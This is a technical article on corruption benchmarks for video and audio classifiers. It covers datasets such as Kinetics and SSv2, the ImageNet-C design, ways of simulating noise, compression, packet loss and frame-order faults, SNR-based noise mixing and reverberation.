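# Corruption benchmarks for video and audio classifiers, and what they tell about performance in real conditions

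## What a corruption benchmark is and what it is used for

A corruption benchmark measures how much accuracy a trained classifier loses when the quality of its input drops. Researchers use software to degrade every item in a labelled test set (with noise, blur, fog, heavy compression, lost network packets or background sound) and run the classifier on the degraded copies. A degradation counts as a corruption only if it leaves the correct label unchanged, so simulated rain qualifies because a clip of someone playing the violin still shows someone playing the violin. Some papers call corruptions "perturbations". Most benchmarks apply each corruption at five severity levels, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), and compare the results with the clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on the original test set.

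### What the classifiers do

A video action classifier takes a short clip, scores each action on a fixed list, and outputs the action with the highest score. It rarely uses every frame. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which extended corruption benchmarking from photographs to video, used 32 frames per clip, each 224 by 224 pixels. In the simplest models, an image network scores each sampled frame separately and the model averages the scores, as *TSM* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2018) describes. More complex models combine information from neighbouring frames as they process them, so that motion and order can affect the answer.

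An audio classifier usually first converts sound into a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy at each frequency and moment. *VGGSound* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2020) converted five seconds of sound into a 257 by 500 spectrogram and trained the kind of network used for photographs to assign it to one of 309 sound classes. Some audio tasks allow several answers, since one recording can contain speech, music and a barking dog.

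### The datasets and their test sets

Eight public datasets recur in work on corrupted video and sound. The best known for video is Kinetics. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) describes 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video, covering 400 human actions. Something-Something v2 (SSv2) contains clips of people handling everyday objects, and *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2023) gives its size as 220,847 clips in 174 classes. For the first version, described in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017), crowdworkers received a caption such as "Dropping something into something", picked the objects and filmed themselves doing it. UCF101 (13,320 clips, 101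 actions) and HMDB51 (6,766 clips, 51 actions) are older and much smaller. Their clips come from only about 2,500 and 3,312 source videos respectively, so they are less independent than the totals suggest. For example, seven UCF101 clips show the same person brushing their hair.

The largest sound dataset is AudioSet, which has 2,084,320 ten-second YouTube clips and 527 classes, according to Google's *AudioSet* page. Human raters marked which sounds were present, and *Audio Set*, by Gemmeke, Ellis and colleagues, reports an average of 2.7 labels per clip. VGGSound, by Chen and colleagues, has 199,467 ten-second YouTube clips with one label each. The clips were chosen so that the source of the sound is visible, which suits the dataset to models that combine picture and sound. Warden's *Speech Commands* (2018) describes a dataset of 105,829 recordings of single spoken words, each at most one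 second long, covering 35 words and 2,618 speakers. UrbanSound8K has 8,732 excerpts of up to four seconds from Freesound, a site where people share recordings, in ten classes such as siren, drilling and dog bark. Its makers based their list of city sounds partly on noise complaints in New York, according to *FoleySet* (2026).

In all eight datasets, the test clips come from the same collection effort as the training clips. Kay and colleagues searched YouTube for titles that matched their action list, asked paid workers to confirm that the action was there, and set aside 50 clips per class for validation and 100 for testing. Careful builders keep near-copies in the same split. Goyal and colleagues did this with all the videos by any one crowdworker. According to the UrbanSound8K description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, reshuffling the ten predefined folds puts related excerpts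 on both sides of the split and inflates scores. But even with such rules, the training and test clips share everything else about how they were collected. For instance, Warden asked his volunteers to record alone in a room with the door closed, to protect their privacy, so neither set has the background conversation that a voice-controlled device will pick up in a busy kitchen.

The test set is deliberately similar to the training data. Clean accuracy estimates how well a model handles new examples from the population it learnt from, so the test set has to come from that population too. Clean accuracy therefore does not directly measure how the model performs with a fogged lens or a bad connection. Schiappa and colleagues start from the observation that most research on action recognition tests models with little or no shift between training and test data.

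### Why frame order matters more in some datasets

The choice of dataset determines what a corruption test can show, and Kinetics and SSv2 are the standard contrast. Lin and colleagues compared two models with the same image network and the same eight input frames. One averaged the scores of single frames, which ignores their order, while the other also exchanged information between neighbouring frames. The frame-averaging model scored 70.6% on Kinetics, against 74.1% for the other model, but on SSv2 it scored only 30.4%, against 61.7%.

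Much of this comes from how the clips were made. To find the right moment in a long YouTube video, Kay and colleagues ran image classifiers on single frames and cut ten seconds around the frames with the strongest response. This selection favoured Kinetics clips whose class can be recognised from a single frame, such as one showing a trumpet at someone's lips or a board under a sail. In SSv2 the worker chose the objects, so the objects reveal little about the class, and many classes differ only in what happens to the objects. For example, the frames of a box being opened, played backwards, show a box being closed.

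The contrast is one of degree, though. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) tested people instead of networks. They showed viewers the frames of a clip in shuffled order, alternating between the left and right halves of the screen to avoid false motion, and asked them to choose the action from a list of 5 to 15 similar ones. They then selected the classes where shuffling lowered accuracy by more than 40 points in Kinetics or 60 in Something-Something, plus the classes that viewers often confused with these. This gave 32 of the 400 Kinetics classes and 18 of the 174 Something-Something classes. Shuffling greatly reduced accuracy on facial actions such as yawning and sneezing. Yet viewers still recognised many Something-Something classes from shuffled frames, although the dataset's creators had tried to prevent this.

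Networks show a similar pattern. In *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (2017), shuffling the frames greatly reduced accuracy on Something-Something but had little effect on UCF101. Newer tests have the same problem. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that video-language models, which answer written questions about a clip, keep over 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames are shuffled.

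Temporal corruptions depend on several consecutive frames or on their order. Schiappa and colleagues reversed, shuffled and froze frames and found only minor losses on Kinetics, UCF101 and HMDB51, but larger ones on SSv2. A small loss on Kinetics is weak evidence that a model can handle scrambled video, since the task may not require knowing the frame order.

### The ImageNet-C design

Speech researchers had standard test sets with added noise by 2000. For images, the design that later video and audio benchmarks adapted came from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their ImageNet-C starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 object classes, and applies 15 types of corruption in four groups:

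- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression

Each corruption type has five severity levels, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation within a level, so that each image has a different fog pattern, for example. They released the corrupted images as files, so different laboratories can test on identical images and cannot pick corruptions that favor their own models.

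The model under test is trained on clean images, though its developers may add other training data, crop and mirror the images, and even use distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise. They should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and if they do they should say so. A deployed camera will meet degradations that are not in the benchmark, and the 15 types can stand in for those only if they are equally new to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that fitting the test corruptions directly would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness. For tuning, they supplied one extra corruption per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation.

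An experiment by Yi and colleagues shows how narrow the benefit of such training can be. They trained a small video network on 40 Kinetics classes twelve times, each with a different corruption at severity 3, and compared the results with the same network trained on clean clips. Training on shot noise, the grain caused by the randomness of light, raised accuracy on shot noise from 57.4% to 73.6%. But it lowered accuracy on fog from 39.0% to 34.8%, and average accuracy over all twelve corruptions from 65.8% to 61.4%. Nine of the twelve networks had a lower average than the one trained on clean clips. This was one small network at one severity level, but it shows the pattern the rule guards against, a large gain on the corruption used in training and little or no gain on others.

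### The quantity being estimated

Yi and colleagues write the corruption robustness of a classifier *f* as an expected accuracy:

$$R_f = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P_C}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(c(x),\,y) \sim P_{(c(X),\,Y)}}\big[\,f(c(x)) = y\,\big]\,\Big]$$

Here *x* is a clip, *y* its correct label and *c* a corruption. The inner expression is 1 when the classifier labels the corrupted clip correctly and 0 otherwise, so its average over clips is the accuracy under that corruption. The outer average is over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world, as given by the distribution *P_C*. Unlike an adversarial attack, which searches for the small change that most harms one particular classifier, the corruptions don't depend on the classifier, and the benchmark reports an average over them.

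Nobody knows *P_C*, how often each corruption occurs in real conditions, so the benchmark substitutes a finite list of corruptions and weights them equally. The list used by Yi and colleagues has twelve types at five levels, which makes 60 combinations, so extreme fog and the mildest compression each count for one sixtieth of the result.

Weighting all corruptions equally can affect which model ranks higher. On the corrupted Kinetics clips of Yi and colleagues, the networks SlowFast and TAM average 54.3% and 50.8% accuracy. Under shot noise, which is worst in dim scenes, SlowFast scores 33.4% and TAM 47.6%. On the other eleven corruptions, SlowFast leads by about five points on average. TAM would therefore overtake SlowFast if shot noise made up more than roughly 26% of the degraded footage, with the rest spread evenly. In the benchmark, that share is one in twelve, or 8%, so the published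 ranking could well be wrong for a night-time security camera.

The mix of corruptions in a benchmark determines how much each kind counts. Noise accounts for three of the 15 types in ImageNet-C, 20 of the 90 corruptions that Schiappa and colleagues applied to video, and only one of the 12 types used by Yi and colleagues. Yi and colleagues deliberately cut back noise and blur and added weather and transmission faults to come closer to natural conditions. That choice seems sensible, but it rests on judgement rather than a count of real faults. A less discussed simplification is that the benchmark applies every corruption to every clip, as though degradation and content were unrelated. In real footage, rain is much more likely in clips of windsurfing than in clips of people brushing their teeth.

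### Diagnosis and forecast

Corruption benchmarks have two uses. One is to diagnose which degradations hurt a model. They suit this well because the clip, label and model stay the same and only the corruption changes, so the corruption must have caused any drop in performance. The developer looks at one corruption at a time, so it does not matter how the benchmark weights them in an average. A developer who sees SlowFast drop from 69.2% on clean clips to 33.4% under shot noise has good reason to test it on dark footage, but whether the simulated noise resembles the actual camera's noise remains to be checked.

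The other use is to forecast which model will do better in the field. Hendrycks and Dietterich had this use in mind when they wrote that progress on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains" because its corruptions are diverse and numerous. A claim that one model "is more robust" than another because its average score under corruption is higher is usually a forecast of this kind. The forecast holds only if the benchmark's corruptions and their weights are close enough to the faults that occur where the model will be used. The models must also keep the same ranking under changes that no corruption imitates, such as new locations, people, cameras or seasons. These changes are natural distribution shifts, which arise in collecting real recordings without any artificial editing. A corrupted Kinetics clip shows the same performers in the same rooms as the original, so the benchmark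 holds constant much of what changes in the field.

The design of a corruption benchmark does not guarantee that its ranking of models will hold in real conditions. Checking this requires testing the same models on both corrupted clips and recordings that differ for natural reasons. For photographs, the earlier studies that Yi and colleagues cite had mixed results. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic corruptions did not imply robustness to natural shifts, while Hendrycks and a later group of co-authors found that methods that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry images.

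## Building a corrupted video test set

How closely the artificial faults in a corrupted test set resemble real ones depends largely on technical choices that never appear in a table of results. Builders usually decode each clip into frames, degrade the frames and save the result, and the model's loading code then selects the frames it needs. To simulate transmission faults, they instead encode the clip, damage the encoded file and decode what is left. The order of operations matters because each one can weaken or amplify the damage done before it.

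### The source clip is already degraded

Almost all public video has passed through a lossy codec, a program that discards visual detail to make files smaller, so the frames that a benchmark treats as clean already have some smeared texture and blocky edges. In *Lost in Transmission*, Chang and Fu (2022) looked through a random sample of 400 Kinetics videos and found that some had blocky patches that moved with the motion in the picture, as they would after a transmission fault. Such clips probably lower clean accuracy a little, and with it the baseline for every measured drop.

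Compression already in the source clips also changes the effect of simulated compression. If a builder re-encodes every clip at 500 kilobits per second, a clip that arrived at 300 loses little, while one that arrived at 3,000 loses most of its detail, so the same severity level damages the two clips very differently. The builder can't restore detail that was lost earlier, but can record the bit rate and resolution of each source file and check whether the measured drops in performance depend on them.

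### Resizing before or after

Source videos come in many sizes, and most classifiers take frames of about 224 by 224 pixels. Whether the builder adds the corruption before or after shrinking the frame can change its strength several times over. Shrinking a frame by a factor *k* in each direction, with proper averaging, replaces each block of *k* × *k* pixels by its mean. Independent noise with standard deviation σ then falls to

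$$\sigma_{\text{after}} = \frac{\sigma}{k}.$$

Shrinking a frame from 1,080 pixels high to 256 reduces it by a factor *k* of about 4.2, which leaves less than a quarter of the noise and narrows an eight-pixel blur to about two pixels. Noise added after shrinking keeps its full strength. Corrupting clips at their original size therefore gives low-resolution clips a harsher test than high-resolution ones.

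Resizing all the video to a common size before corrupting it removes this difference, which suits a benchmark that compares models. Schiappa and colleagues, for example, simulate a shaking camera by cropping 256 by 256 frames to a 224 by 224 window at random positions. For a test of one camera, corrupting before resizing is more realistic, because sensor noise arises at full resolution, before the camera compresses the picture.

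### Noise, blur and weather

For a pixel value *x* between 0 and 1, the standard noise recipes are short:

- Gaussian noise, which imitates poor light, adds a random number: *x* + *n*, with *n* drawn from a normal distribution.
- Speckle noise scales the random number by the brightness of the pixel: *x* + *x·n*.
- Shot noise draws a photon count from a Poisson distribution with mean *λx* and divides it by *λ*. A smaller *λ* stands for less light and gives a grainier picture.
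- Impulse noise replaces a fixed share of the pixels with black or white.

The builder of a video test set can draw new noise for every frame or reuse one pattern for the whole clip. Redrawing matches real sensor grain, which changes from frame to frame, while a fixed pattern matches dirt on a lens. A model that averages over frames can cancel part of the redrawn noise but none of a fixed pattern. But redrawn noise also creates changes between frames that have nothing to do with the action, and Yi and colleagues suspect that these changes mislead models that look for motion.

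A model's accuracy can depend heavily on whether a corruption stays constant through a clip or changes from frame to frame. Schiappa and colleagues tested camera rotation both ways, tilting all the frames of a clip by one angle or each frame by a new random angle. On Kinetics, SlowFast kept 70% of its clean accuracy under the constant tilt and 83% under the changing one. On SSv2, where motion matters more, it kept 76% under the constant tilt and only 10% under the changing one. The angle of a hand-held camera drifts smoothly, so a more realistic test would sample a smooth path of angles.

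The recipes for blur also come from photographs. Defocus blur spreads each pixel over a disk, motion blur smears the frame along a line, and zoom blur averages copies of the frame at increasing magnification. Applied frame by frame, the motion-blur recipe smears the whole picture, even the parts that are still, so it imitates a jolted camera fairly well but a fast hand in front of a steady camera poorly. Averaging neighbouring frames imitates the fast hand better, although at ordinary frame rates it can leave a row of ghost images instead of a continuous smear.

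Weather is the hardest family to move from photographs to video. The ImageNet-C recipes paste a random texture of fog, frost or snow over a picture. If software draws that texture afresh for each frame, the frost flickers and every snowflake jumps to a new place thirty times a second. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, a benchmark for models that estimate motion and depth, rebuilt the recipes to avoid this. Their frost stays in place on the lens, and their snow and rain consist of particles that follow paths through a three-dimensional scene. For fog they used a standard optical model,

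$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}),$$

where *J* is the clear pixel, *A* the colour of the fog, *d* the distance to the object and *β* the density of the fog, so that distant objects fade first. They kept independent noise per frame for the noise types. The method needs to know the distance of every pixel and the position of the camera. Oei and colleagues could estimate both because their source was rendered footage from a pair of virtual cameras. For a phone video from YouTube, a builder would have to guess the distances with a separate model, whose errors would become part of the corruption.

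### Compression and frame rate

Video codecs save space by storing a few complete frames, called keyframes, and encoding the others mainly as differences from earlier frames. Yi and colleagues used the codec H.265 in two modes. In average bit rate (ABR) mode, the user fixes the number of bits per second, so a busy scene with splashing water has lower visual quality than a person sitting still. In constant rate factor (CRF) mode, the user fixes an approximate level of visual quality and the file size varies. ABR imitates a connection of limited capacity, and CRF imitates an archive that stores everything at the same modest quality. ABR tends to damage clips with a lot of movement most, so in an action dataset it affects some classes more than others.

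Schiappa and colleagues instead used two older video codecs, MPEG-1 and MPEG-2, together with JPEG, which compresses each frame separately. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) introduces 12 video perturbations for systems that match clips to text. It criticises JPEG and similar frame-by-frame corruptions because they miss how degradation in video develops across frames. This criticism is fair for recordings from phones and streaming services, but weaker for cameras that send video as a series of JPEG pictures, a format known as MJPEG.

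A lower frame rate is easy to simulate by dropping frames, but its effect depends on how the loading code samples the clip. Suppose a model takes 32 frames by sampling every second frame. At 30 frames per second, these span about two seconds. If the builder cuts the rate to 10 and the code still samples every second frame, the 32 frames span more than six seconds and every movement looks three times as fast. If the code instead spaces the 32 frames evenly over the whole clip, the model receives nearly the same pictures as before.

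### How one bit error or lost packet spreads

A bit error flips individual bits in the encoded file, and a lost packet removes a whole stretch of it. Lost packets are more common on internet connections. Some benchmarks imitate both by editing the decoded picture. Schiappa and colleagues describe impulse noise as a simulation of bit errors, and *RobustFormer* (2026) illustrates packet loss as gaps in the frame. Real faults look different because of how a decoder rebuilds the picture.

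The damage first spreads within a frame. Codecs use codes of varying length, so after one wrong bit the decoder can misread everything up to the next marker where it can restart. The damage then spreads to later frames. To rebuild frame 6, the decoder copies blocks from frame 5, shifts them along the recorded motion and adds the stored differences. If part of frame 5 is wrong, the error is copied into frame 6 and moves with the object it covers. The same happens in each following frame until the next keyframe. The earlier in the group a fault occurs, the more frames it can affect, up to the whole group if the fault is in the keyframe.

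In *Bitstream-Corrupted Video Recovery*, a dataset for repairing damaged video, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how many frames are visibly damaged when parts of the compressed data are lost. They encoded clips with the widely used H.264 codec in groups of 16 frames, then removed fragments of data from randomly chosen frames. They controlled the probability of hitting each frame, the position of the fragment in the frame's data, and its size. In one version they hit each frame with a probability of 1 in 16, or about 6%, and nearly 30% of all frames were visibly damaged. If every fault lasted until the end of its group, the expected share would be about 40%. The measured share is lower partly because they did not count very slight changes, and probably also because later frames do not always copy from the damaged area.

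A more realistic method is to send the video over a simulated network. Chang and Fu streamed clips from a computer to itself over an emulated connection, using settings measured on real links, including a Wi-Fi link in Nepal with 4.77% packet loss and very little bandwidth. Packet loss caused smears and blocks, while low bandwidth cut off the end of the video, a fault that editing pixels would not have reproduced. With the Nepal settings, the median length of SSv2 clips fell from 4.17 seconds to 0.08 seconds, which is one or two frames. Chang and Fu streamed in real time, which is slow. At that speed, 20,000 ten-second clips would take about 56 hours per network setting on a single stream.

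Some damaged files cannot be decoded at all, and the builder has to decide what to do with them. Chang and Fu computed accuracy only over the videos that remained readable, which leaves the worst failures out of the average. If a model gets 60% of the readable clips right and one clip in five is unreadable, a user gets correct answers for only 48% of all clips. On one small segmentation dataset, only one clip stayed readable on all their links, so the scores for that dataset come from that clip.

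Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving intact the headers, which tell the decoder how to read the rest of the file. They argue that headers make up less than 0.01% of a file and that damage to them is a matter for engineers rather than vision researchers. That is reasonable for a study of picture repair, but for a security camera, a file that will not open is also a failure. Test results for that use should therefore include the share of unreadable clips alongside accuracy.

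Huang, Li and colleagues built both versions in *Towards Bitstream-corrupted Harsh Visual Understanding* (2026). Their dataset, CHP, takes clips from UCF101 and two datasets of human poses and encodes each clip twice, as H.264 and as MJPEG. MJPEG stores every frame separately, so a fault cannot spread to later frames. Software divides each file into short segments, selects some at random, and flips bits in them, deletes bytes, or does both. Each type of corruption has three strengths, which affect from under 1% to about 5% of the bytes. Every setting has one variant that protects the structural information in the file and one that does not. When a file fails to decode normally, Huang and colleagues use a more tolerant decoding mode to recover what they can.

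The share of damaged bytes is evidently not a consistent measure of severity across codecs or tasks. Without the paper's proposed repair, all five captioning models did worse on the damaged H.264 files than on the damaged MJPEG files, while most of the pose-estimation models did better on H.264.

### Shuffled, reversed and frozen frames

Corruptions of frame order need no image processing. Schiappa and colleagues stored a list of frame numbers for each clip and let the loading code read the frames in that order. Their five types are:

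- sampling, which skips frames at various rates
- reversal, which plays the clip backwards, also at various rates
- jumbling, which cuts the clip into segments and shuffles the frames inside each one
- box jumbling, which keeps the segments intact and shuffles their order
- freezing, which repeats the previous frame at random points

Reversal can turn one SSv2 action into another, so a builder has to check whether the label still holds.

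How hard these corruptions are depends on which frames the model samples. The mildest form of jumbling shuffles frames within segments of four. Timesformer takes eight frames from a Kinetics clip, one in every 32. The shuffling moves each of these by at most three places, so they stay in the right order. SlowFast takes one frame in two and can receive neighbouring frames in the wrong order. The same corrupted clip therefore tests SlowFast's reliance on frame order but hardly tests Timesformer's. A builder who wants to compare how much models rely on order should shuffle the frames after sampling. Shuffling before sampling better imitates a faulty recording, but it has less effect on models that sample sparsely.

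The freezing recipe has a similar weakness. Schiappa and colleagues meant it to imitate a buffering video, but if each frame freezes independently with probability *f*, a picture stays on the screen for 1/(1 − *f*) frames on average. Even with *f* at 0.9, that is ten frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second, and a buffering stall can easily last several seconds. Drawing the start and length of each stall at random would imitate buffering more closely.

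Sampling several excerpts from a video can also hide a brief fault. For Kinetics, Schiappa and colleagues took ten evenly spaced excerpts from each video, a common procedure that combines ten sets of scores into one answer. A one-second fault affects only some of the excerpts, and the scores from the others can outweigh it. A live system that classifies each excerpt as it arrives has no other scores to offset the fault.

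### The main test sets

Yi and colleagues built Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C from subsets of the two large datasets, with 200 and 87 classes. They divided their 12 corruption types by where the fault arises. Acquisition faults, such as shot noise and fog, occur when the camera records the scene. Processing faults, such as compression, bit errors, packet loss and a changed frame rate, occur afterwards. They also separated spatial corruptions, which software computes from one frame at a time, from temporal ones. These divisions help with diagnosis. For example, a classifier that is weak against acquisition faults needs a better camera or lighting, while one that is weak against processing faults needs a better codec or connection.

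Schiappa and colleagues made HMDB51-P, UCF101-P, Kinetics400-P and SSv2-P from four datasets, keeping all the classes. They applied 18 types of corruption at five levels, which gives 90 variants of every clip. The types fall into five families: noise (four), blur (three), digital compression (three), temporal (five) and camera motion (three). The list leaves out weather and transmission faults but adds changes to frame order and camera movement.

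Both groups corrupt whole clips that contain one action each. That does not suit temporal action detection, where a model has to find the start and end of each action in a long video. If every frame is corrupted, an error could come from failing to recognise the action or from failing to locate it. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Temporal Action Detection Models Against Temporal Corruptions*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore corrupted only the central 1%, 5% or 10% of each action's frames. That is about one to twelve frames in a four-second action at 30 frames per second.

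Zeng and colleagues used five corruptions: black frames, motion blur, overexposure, something blocking the camera, and packet loss. They applied them to 213 sports videos to make THUMOS14-C, and to the roughly 5,000 validation videos of a larger dataset to make ActivityNet-v1.3-C. They placed the corruptions at the centre of the action because faults there lowered scores the most, so faults at random moments should lower them less. In the supplementary material, they also put two corruptions on the same frames, and both detectors they tried scored well below their results for a single corruption. Standard benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, although real clips are often dim, shaky and heavily compressed at once.

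| Test set | Source clips | Corruption types × levels | What the corruption affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini Kinetics-C | 200 Kinetics classes | 12 × 5 | whole clip |
| Mini SSV2-C | 87 SSv2 classes | 12 × 5 | whole clip |
| HMDB51-P | 1,529 | 18 × 5 (137,610 clips) | whole clip |
| UCF101-P | 3,782 | 18 × 5 (340,380 clips) | whole clip |
| Kinetics400-P | 17,963 | 18 × 5 (1,616,670 clips) | whole clip |
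| SSv2-P | 24,777 | 18 × 5 (2,229,930 clips) | whole clip |
| THUMOS14-C | 213 long videos | 5 × 3 | centre of each action |
| ActivityNet-v1.3-C | about 5,000 long videos | 5 × 3 | centre of each action |
| CHP | UCF101 and two pose datasets | 3 × 3, in two codecs | encoded file |

*Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (2026) introduces PVRBench, a test set for models that answer questions about videos. It has about 9,000 videos, 52,000 questions and 12 types of synthetic perturbation. For plain action classifiers, the sets by Yi and colleagues and by Schiappa and colleagues are still the natural points of comparison.

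Many researchers now assemble a small test set of their own, and their choice of corruptions can determine which model appears most robust. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested five video models on 1,653 clips from EGTEA, a collection of first-person cooking videos, with six corruptions at three levels. One corruption, elastic distortion, warps the picture as if seen through moving water, and it sharply reduced every model's accuracy. Averaged over all six corruptions, the older model V-JEPA 1 kept the largest share of its clean accuracy, 87.4% against 87.2% for the newer V-JEPA 2.1. Without elastic distortion, V-JEPA 2.1 led with 97.2% against 93.1% for V-JEPA 1.

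### Saving the corrupted clips or generating them on the fly

Schiappa and colleagues saved every corrupted clip, as Hendrycks and Dietterich had done with their images. Kinetics400-P contains 1,616,670 clips of about ten seconds, or roughly 187 days of video. At one megabyte per clip, that is 1.6 terabytes. Storing the frame-order corruptions as lists of frame numbers avoids saving video for 25 of the 90 variants. Running the models is even more demanding than storage, since each has to process the test set 90 times. Oei and colleagues used a single severity level because one model's output for their 20 corruptions already took up 2.1 terabytes.

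Saving the clips in an ordinary compressed format also damages them. Codecs discard fine detail, including noise, so saving a noisy clip at a moderate bit rate removes part of the noise and blurs the rest of the picture. One remedy is to save without loss, which makes the files much larger. Another is to compress very lightly and put the clean clips through the same step, so that both sets carry the same extra damage. Chang and Fu did something similar for one object-tracking dataset. Streaming left visible faults in those videos even over a good connection, so they used the versions streamed over a clean link as the baseline.

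Generating corruptions while the test runs needs almost no storage and extends easily to new data. Schiappa and colleagues offer code on their project page that converts any video dataset into a corrupted one. But the results then depend on the random numbers, the order of resizing and corruption, and the versions of the codec and decoding software, so a written description is not enough to reproduce them. For example, Schiappa and colleagues define shot noise by a Poisson distribution in their main paper, but in the supplementary material they describe it as replacing a growing share of pixels, in the same words they use for impulse noise. One of the two descriptions is probably a mistake, and the only way to tell which is to check the code.

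In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy and Gushchin (2026) make the same complaint about deliberate attacks on video classifiers. They argue that published numbers are hard to reproduce because implementations are scattered and incompatible, and they offer a shared framework that standardizes how software loads and alters each video.

Corruption code cannot reproduce a test set if the source videos have disappeared. Kinetics400-P has 17,963 source clips, about a tenth fewer than the 20,000 in the Kinetics validation set, probably because some YouTube videos had gone offline before the download. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025), which corrupts picture and sound together, distributes one of its sets as YouTube links and had to leave out those that no longer worked. Two laboratories that download such a set a year apart will test on different clips, which alone can make their accuracies differ by a percentage point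 or so.

For most builders, it works best to save some corrupted clips and generate others at run time. Clips with transmission and compression faults are worth saving because the faults depend on external software and the damaged files are small. Code can add noise, blur and camera movement at run time, provided that each clip has its own fixed random seed, so that the processing order and the number of machines don't change the result. For changes to frame order, a list of frame numbers is enough. Publishing a list of the clips used, with a checksum for each file, lets others check whether they have the same test set.

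## Building a corrupted audio test set, alone or together with video

Sound is easier to corrupt than video. A digital recording is a single list of numbers, often 16,000 or 44,100 per second, so noise can be added as a second list of the same length, summed with the first number by number. It is harder to decide how loud the noise should be, where to get it and, if the clip includes video, whether to corrupt both at once.

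### Mixing noise at a chosen ratio

Most audio benchmarks set the strength of added noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the original clip divided by the power of the noise. Power is the mean of the squared sample values. Engineers express the ratio in decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the clip and the noise have equal power. At 10 dB, the clip has ten times the power of the noise. Lower ratios make the test harder.

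Mixing takes four steps:

1. Cut the noise to the length of the clip, or repeat it if it is too short.
2. Square the samples of the clip and average them to get *P*_signal, then do the same for the noise to get *P*_noise.
3. Multiply every noise sample by the factor

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{10^{\,\mathrm{SNR}/10}\;P_{\text{noise}}}}$$

4. Add the scaled noise to the clip, sample by sample.

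The formula works because multiplying the noise by β multiplies its power by β². Suppose a clip has power 0.01, so that a typical sample is about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise has power 1. Then β is 0.001 at 40 dB, 0.032 at 10 dB and 0.1 at 0 dB. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) mixes noise into speech at set ratios to test transcription programs. *AVROBUSTBENCH* follows this approach, using the formula above.

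Clipping and mismatched sampling rates are easy to miss when mixing noise into a clip. Ordinary sound files cut off any value beyond −1 or 1. If a loud clip and the noise each have power 0.1, roughly one sample in forty passes the limit, which adds harsh, unintended distortion. Turning down the whole mixture before saving it prevents this and leaves the SNR unchanged. The noise also needs the same sampling rate as the clip. A noise recording sampled at 44,100 Hz and added sample by sample to a 16,000 Hz clip plays 2.8 times too slowly and about an octave and a half too low.

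Mixing at a fixed SNR scales the noise to each clip, so a whispered word gets quieter noise than a shouted one. In a real kitchen, the extractor fan is equally loud in both cases, so the whispered word has a lower SNR. A constant noise level is therefore more realistic for testing one device in one place, but it requires recordings whose original loudness is known, which is rarely the case for YouTube clips.

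### When the labelled sound fills only part of the clip

The formula averages power over the whole clip, so when the labelled sound is short, the SNR during that sound can be far from the nominal value. For example, a ten-second recording might be silent except for half a second of barking with power 0.2. The clip's average power is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and noise added at a nominal 0 dB also has power 0.01. The bark therefore has 20 times the power of the noise around it, an SNR of 13 dB.

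If the clip also has steady background music with power 0.01 and a quieter bark with power 0.001, its average power is still about 0.01, the same as the noise, but the bark is now 10 dB below the noise. Both clips count as 0 dB in the results, although the bark is 23 dB quieter in the second, a difference of more than two severity levels in *AVROBUSTBENCH*, whose levels are 10 dB apart.

The error shrinks as the sound fills more of the clip. A half-second word in an otherwise silent one-second recording gains only 3 dB. Silence in the noise recording can cause a similar error. If a thunder recording has one half-second clap in ten seconds, its average power is low, so the formula turns it up until the clap is 13 dB louder than the clip's average.

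A builder who knows when the labelled sound starts and stops can compute the signal power over that stretch alone. If those times are unknown, the loudest part of the clip is a workable substitute, though in the example with the music it would be the wrong sound. Speckle noise largely avoids the problem because it multiplies each sample by a random number, so the noise is loud only where the clip is loud and vanishes in the silences.

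### Rooms, codecs and other alterations

Reverberation is the main corruption that noise cannot imitate. Software adds it with a room impulse response, which is what a microphone in the room would record after one very short click: the click, then its reflections from the walls. If *h* is this response and *x* the clip, the reverberant clip is

$$y[t] = \sum_{k} h[k]\,x[t-k],$$

so every past sample keeps sounding, more and more faintly, under the present one. The usual measure of reverberation is RT60, the time a sound takes to fall by 60 dB. Shah and colleagues estimated it for simulated rooms with Sabine's formula, RT60 = 0.161 *V*/*A*, where *V* is the volume in cubic metres and *A* the area of the surfaces multiplied by the share of sound they absorb. A room of 5 by 4 by 2.5 metres has 50 cubic metres of air and 85 square metres of surface. If the surfaces absorb 20% of the sound, RT60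 is about 0.5 seconds. With bare tiles that absorb 5%, it is 1.9 seconds. Shah and colleagues used rooms that average 0.27 seconds at their mildest level and 1.33 at their strongest. Most source clips already contain the echo of the room where someone recorded them, so the result is one room heard inside another.

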